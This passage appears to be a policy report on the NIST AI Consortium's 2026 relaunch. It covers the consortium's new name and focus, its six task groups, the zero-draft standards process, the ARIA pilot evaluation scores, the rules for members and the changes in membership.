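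NIST also left its earlier promise of openness off the new page, where it promises only that the consortium's work will "provide a hub" for interested parties.

### Expansion or retreat from safety

NIST said the new name reflected the group's "newly expanded goals". In the announcement, it said the consortium would continue "some of its previous work" while concentrating on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would also promote the use of American AI. By July, NIST was writing "much" rather than "some" on its questions page. In the Federal Register notice, however, NIST described the consortium's "refocused direction", which suggests that some work would get less attention.

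Reporters focused on the removal of "safety" from the consortium's name. FedScoop described the Action Plan's wording as part of a "trend away from safety", and MeriTalk noted that NIST had dropped the same word from the institute's name a year earlier. The National opened its report with the removal and said that many people saw Trump's AI policy as a reaction to Biden's.

NIST is right that the range of subjects is wider, since the 2023 notice did not include agriculture or data centres. The reporters are also right that NIST no longer gives safety as the reason for the work. This change matters because the term "measurement science" does not specify what to measure. Researchers who study an AI system in a hospital could measure how much time it saves doctors or how often it gives dangerous advice. The 2023 notice gave them a reason to measure the dangerous advice first. The Action Plan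 calls for NIST to find out how much AI raises productivity in fields such as healthcare, and the 2026 summary does not make safety a competing priority.

The change seems to have affected some kinds of safety work much more than others. Work on severe misuse is secure, because NIST restarted the consortium's chemical and biological group and added security vulnerabilities to the expertise it wants. Fairness and the study of AI's effects on people lost the most, but some of that work continues. One of the six new task groups will study bias and misinformation in language models, although the Action Plan had directed NIST to remove misinformation from the AI RMF. The group's stated goal is to make the models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.

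## The NIST AI Consortium since May 2026: task groups, rules and members

NIST divided the relaunched consortium into six task groups and tightened the rules on what members may say in public. By October 2026, it listed about 190 members. NIST has published only a sentence or two about each group, and it says on its application page that only members will get the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. But some of the groups support NIST projects that already have a public record, which gives a fair idea of the work their members could do.

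### The six task groups

The table summarises the descriptions that NIST published in July 2026. NIST did not say what members of the annotation group would supply, so that entry is a guess based on how the related NIST programme works.

| Task group | What goes in | What should come out |
|---|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Input from people who develop, use and study AI | A preliminary standard on testing AI systems, for a private standards body to develop |
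| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Methods for judging records of people using AI | A tool kit for NIST's ARIA evaluations |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Views from different sectors and types of organisation | A prioritised set of gaps, barriers and open questions |
| BENGAL | Joint work with the intelligence research agency IARPA on the weaknesses of language models | Models that intelligence analysts can use with confidence |
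| AI Documentation Cards | Existing best practices and community input | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Members' knowledge of new evaluation methods | Shared insights, with no named product |

TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its design requirements, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. A hospital chatbot could meet its specification but fail validation because its answers are too long for nurses to read.

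The group on evaluation methods has the widest subject, but its modest goal is to list open questions rather than answer them. A large consortium is well suited to this because the work needs many points of view and little confidential data.

BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is more specialised and covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack. These problems are especially serious in intelligence work, where an analyst might give a model secret reports alongside material an adversary wrote to mislead. NIST has not said whether its special rules for national-security research will apply to BENGAL.

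The chemical and biological group continues work from 2024, but its stated task is only to share insights on measurement. CAISI does the government's own testing of models in these fields, according to slides NIST presented in March 2026.

Three of the five subjects from 2024 no longer have their own group: synthetic content, red-teaming and risk management for generative AI. Safety and security no longer has a general group either, although the chemical and biological group covers part of it. Some of this work continues in BENGAL, which deals with several risks of generative AI, and in the ARIA evaluations, which include red-teaming. None of the six groups obviously covers synthetic content.

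### How a zero draft becomes a standard

Private standards bodies usually write technical standards by consensus among volunteers, which can take years. NIST started its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 because people kept telling it that AI standards were needed sooner and that a wider range of experts should help write them. These aims conflict, since agreement usually takes longer with more participants. To meet both, NIST collects opinions early and gives the standards body a thorough text to start from.

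The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones to prioritise.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it selects.
3. It uses the comments to write a full draft.
4. It revises the draft after further rounds of comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a formal standard.

NIST offered four topics and chose two, TEVV and documentation. One of the rejected topics was technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, which NIST may reconsider if it extends the project.

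NIST published the TEVV outline in July 2025 and the outline for the other topic, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), in September. In both, NIST said it planned to submit the result to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.

Only documentation had reached a full draft by the end of July 2026. That draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), lists the information that developers should or could publish about a model or dataset. NIST took comments on it until 16 September (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026) and said that the next version might be the last before submission.

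The TEVV standard was still at the outline stage. The planned draft will give organisations a general framework for setting objectives and designing tests, but it will not cover specific test methods. A company following the eventual standard could therefore still have to work out for itself how to measure, for example, how often its chatbot invents facts.

The consortium is one of several sources of input to these drafts. Dunietz's slides about the project, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, also list email, listening sessions and a separate working group on coordinating AI standards. NIST announced the consortium's task groups only two months before it released the documentation draft, so much of the drafting had probably happened by then. NIST has not explained how the documentation cards group relates to this draft. The group has a wider remit, which includes templates for whole AI systems and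 for tests.

NIST is also working on TEVV outside the consortium. In August 2026 it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own goals. NIST did not credit the consortium in the announcement.

A finished zero draft is only a proposal, which the standards body can change or decline to take up. Any resulting standard will be voluntary.

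### How annotation feeds the ARIA evaluations

ARIA, or Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, is a NIST programme that studies what happens when people use an AI application. Testers chat with the application, then annotators read the conversations and answer set questions about them, such as whether the application gave out-of-date information. NIST combines these answers into scores. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that the programme does not certify products.

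NIST published the results of a pilot in November 2025, six months before it announced the annotation task group. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The pilot used three harmless scenarios to represent more serious risks:

- **TV Spoilers:** The application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. This represented the protection of private, proprietary or dangerous information.
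- **Meal Planner:** The application had to respect a user's diet and preferences. This represented the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** The application had to give accurate travel advice. This represented the risk that a model confidently states something false.

These scenarios are safe and easy for ordinary people to understand. But a model might treat a plot twist very differently from a password or instructions for making a weapon, and the pilot had no scenario with real secrets for comparison.

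NIST tested applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent them a fixed set of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by asking for driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the application for ordinary purposes and filled in a questionnaire. An application could break a rule by revealing something prohibited or by withholding something permitted, so refusing every request would not have earned a perfect score.

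Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations, according to the full pilot report, AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025). When asked whether an application had broken a rule, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times before calibration, which usually means getting annotators to apply a question in the same way. They could not tell in another 111 cases, about 15 per cent of the answers. In the calibrated set, they reported a violation in 49 of 267 answers, or 18 per cent.

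NIST turned the answers into scores with the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it, a "measurement tree". Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below.

For the pilot, NIST averaged the answers to each question, then averaged across questions to get one score from annotators and another from testers. It used medians for field testing. NIST then took the mean of the annotators' and testers' scores as the result for each type of test, except model testing, which had only annotators' scores. The overall score was the highest of the three results.

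In Pathfinder's red-teaming, for example, the annotators' score was 3.52 and the testers' was 2.24, which average to 2.88. This was higher than the results of the other two tests, so it was also the overall score. NIST published scores for three applications, each on a different task:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
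| B: TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's high overall score came entirely from model testing, in which NIST sent it a few variations on a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, including versions for a vegetarian and for someone with coeliac disease. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the sample was small. They suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, that the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. Readers could not have seen this disagreement between tests from the overall score alone, which is a good reason to publish the whole tree.

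The scores do not show which application is best, because the applications had different tasks and NIST did not calculate the uncertainty in the results. Also, under the definition Greenberg and colleagues use, one tree ranks at or below another only if its score is no higher at every point in the tree. The TV application did better than the meal planner in model testing and worse in field testing, so neither would rank above the other even if they had performed the same task.

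The pilot also shows where the annotation group could help. NIST decided which questions would count towards its measure of validity only after testing ended, and it now wants to make that decision while designing the questions. It also wants to give some answers more weight than others. Members who evaluate AI in hospitals or banks could advise on both. NIST published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations on 18 September 2026, but the manual's NIST listing names seven authors and does not mention the consortium.

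### The rules for members

Organisations that belonged to AISIC do not have to apply again, but they must sign an amendment to their research agreement. NIST sent drafts to all original members whose agreements were still active. New applicants go through screening before NIST invites them to sign. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals cannot join on their own behalf.

The agreement must name everyone who takes part, including people who help only informally or temporarily and those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or other members. A new colleague cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. NIST does not give a reason for the rule. It would make it easier to know who has access to shared research, but it could also discourage members from bringing in an expert briefly.

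The rules on publicity are stricter. The amended agreement permits members to make one public statement about the consortium, which says that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science "to promote innovative and secure development and use of AI". It also says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. NIST tells members not to say anything more and warns of "appropriate action" if they do. Members may share announcements on social media only if NIST published them first.

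A member that wants to publish an outside article, such as an opinion piece, must send NIST the draft. Consortium staff then work with a NIST office to "review and clear" it. NIST does not specify whether this applies only to articles about the consortium, but it probably does, since several members are advocacy groups that regularly comment on AI policy.

NIST does not explain these restrictions either. The disclaimer about products suggests that NIST worries about companies using their membership as advertising, which is reasonable. That worry would justify a ban on implied endorsements, but hardly a rule that NIST must approve a member's opinion piece.

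In 2024 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) announced its membership in almost the same words as the approved statement, except that its version promoted "trustworthy" AI and "its responsible use". But members also said other things about the consortium that year. SIIA wrote that it had helped develop the Generative AI Profile, and Jonas Schuett's biography named his task force. Outsiders know little about the 2024 groups, and much of that comes from remarks like these, which members could not now make without going beyond the approved statement.

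### Who runs the consortium, and whether work resumed

NIST refers to a "Consortium Manager" without naming one. The application page lists Rachel Trello as the contact for comments on the form. Trello works in NIST's AI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division under its chief, Craig Schlenoff, according to NIST's *AI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division Staff*. Jesse Dunietz, who leads the zero drafts project, is in the same division, so the division probably runs the consortium day to day, while NIST's Technology Partnerships Office handles the agreements.

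NIST does not seem to have confirmed that activities resumed in August 2026 as planned. Its updates to the member list and application page on 20 October show that someone was maintaining the consortium, but not that any task group had met.

### Who belongs now

The list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 190 entries, including one federal agency. The number of organisations is slightly lower because Duquesne University, the University at Buffalo and the University at Albany each appear twice, though Kaiser and the accountancy firm KPMG seem to share an entry.

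Of the 225 entries on the list from February 2024, 135 have a clear counterpart on the new one and 90 do not. Another 55 entries are new. This count treats a university and its research foundation as the same member. Some examples:

| | On both lists | Only in February 2024 | Only in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere | Hugging Face, Stability AI, EleutherAI, Allen Institute for AI | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), ElevenLabs |
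| Safety research and testing | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR AI | SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific | Gray Swan, Pattern Labs, Vals AI |
| Civil society | Center for Democracy and Technology, National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, UnidosUS, Data & Society | Black in AI, World Privacy Forum, Future of Life Institute |
| Universities | Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, Cornell | Stanford, Princeton, New York University | Berkeley, Pennsylvania, Virginia |
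| Banks and payments | JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Mastercard | Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Visa | None |
| Defence | Northrop Grumman, Palantir | Booz Allen Hamilton | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX |
| Government | Kansas | California, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |

The largest American model developers are all still members. Several organisations known for openly available models and data no longer belong, including the web archive Common Crawl and the four developers in the table. Meta remains, but the consortium has lost much of its experience with models that anyone can download. It now has fewer labour and civil-rights groups and more defence and cybersecurity companies.

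"New" here means new to the published list. The University of Illinois group said in 2024 that it had joined, and many of the other 54 may also have joined that year.

NIST still counted more than 290 organisations in March 2026, and it has not explained when or why the list became much shorter. An organisation may be missing without having resigned, either because it had not finished signing the amendment or because its original agreement was no longer active. Organisations missing from the list may also still work with NIST. SecureBio, for example, was among CAISI's partners in March.

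The biggest developers gained another channel to the government on 4 October 2026, when Trump announced a White House task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its job includes putting into practice a safety accord between Trump and the heads of six companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. All six companies are on the consortium's list.
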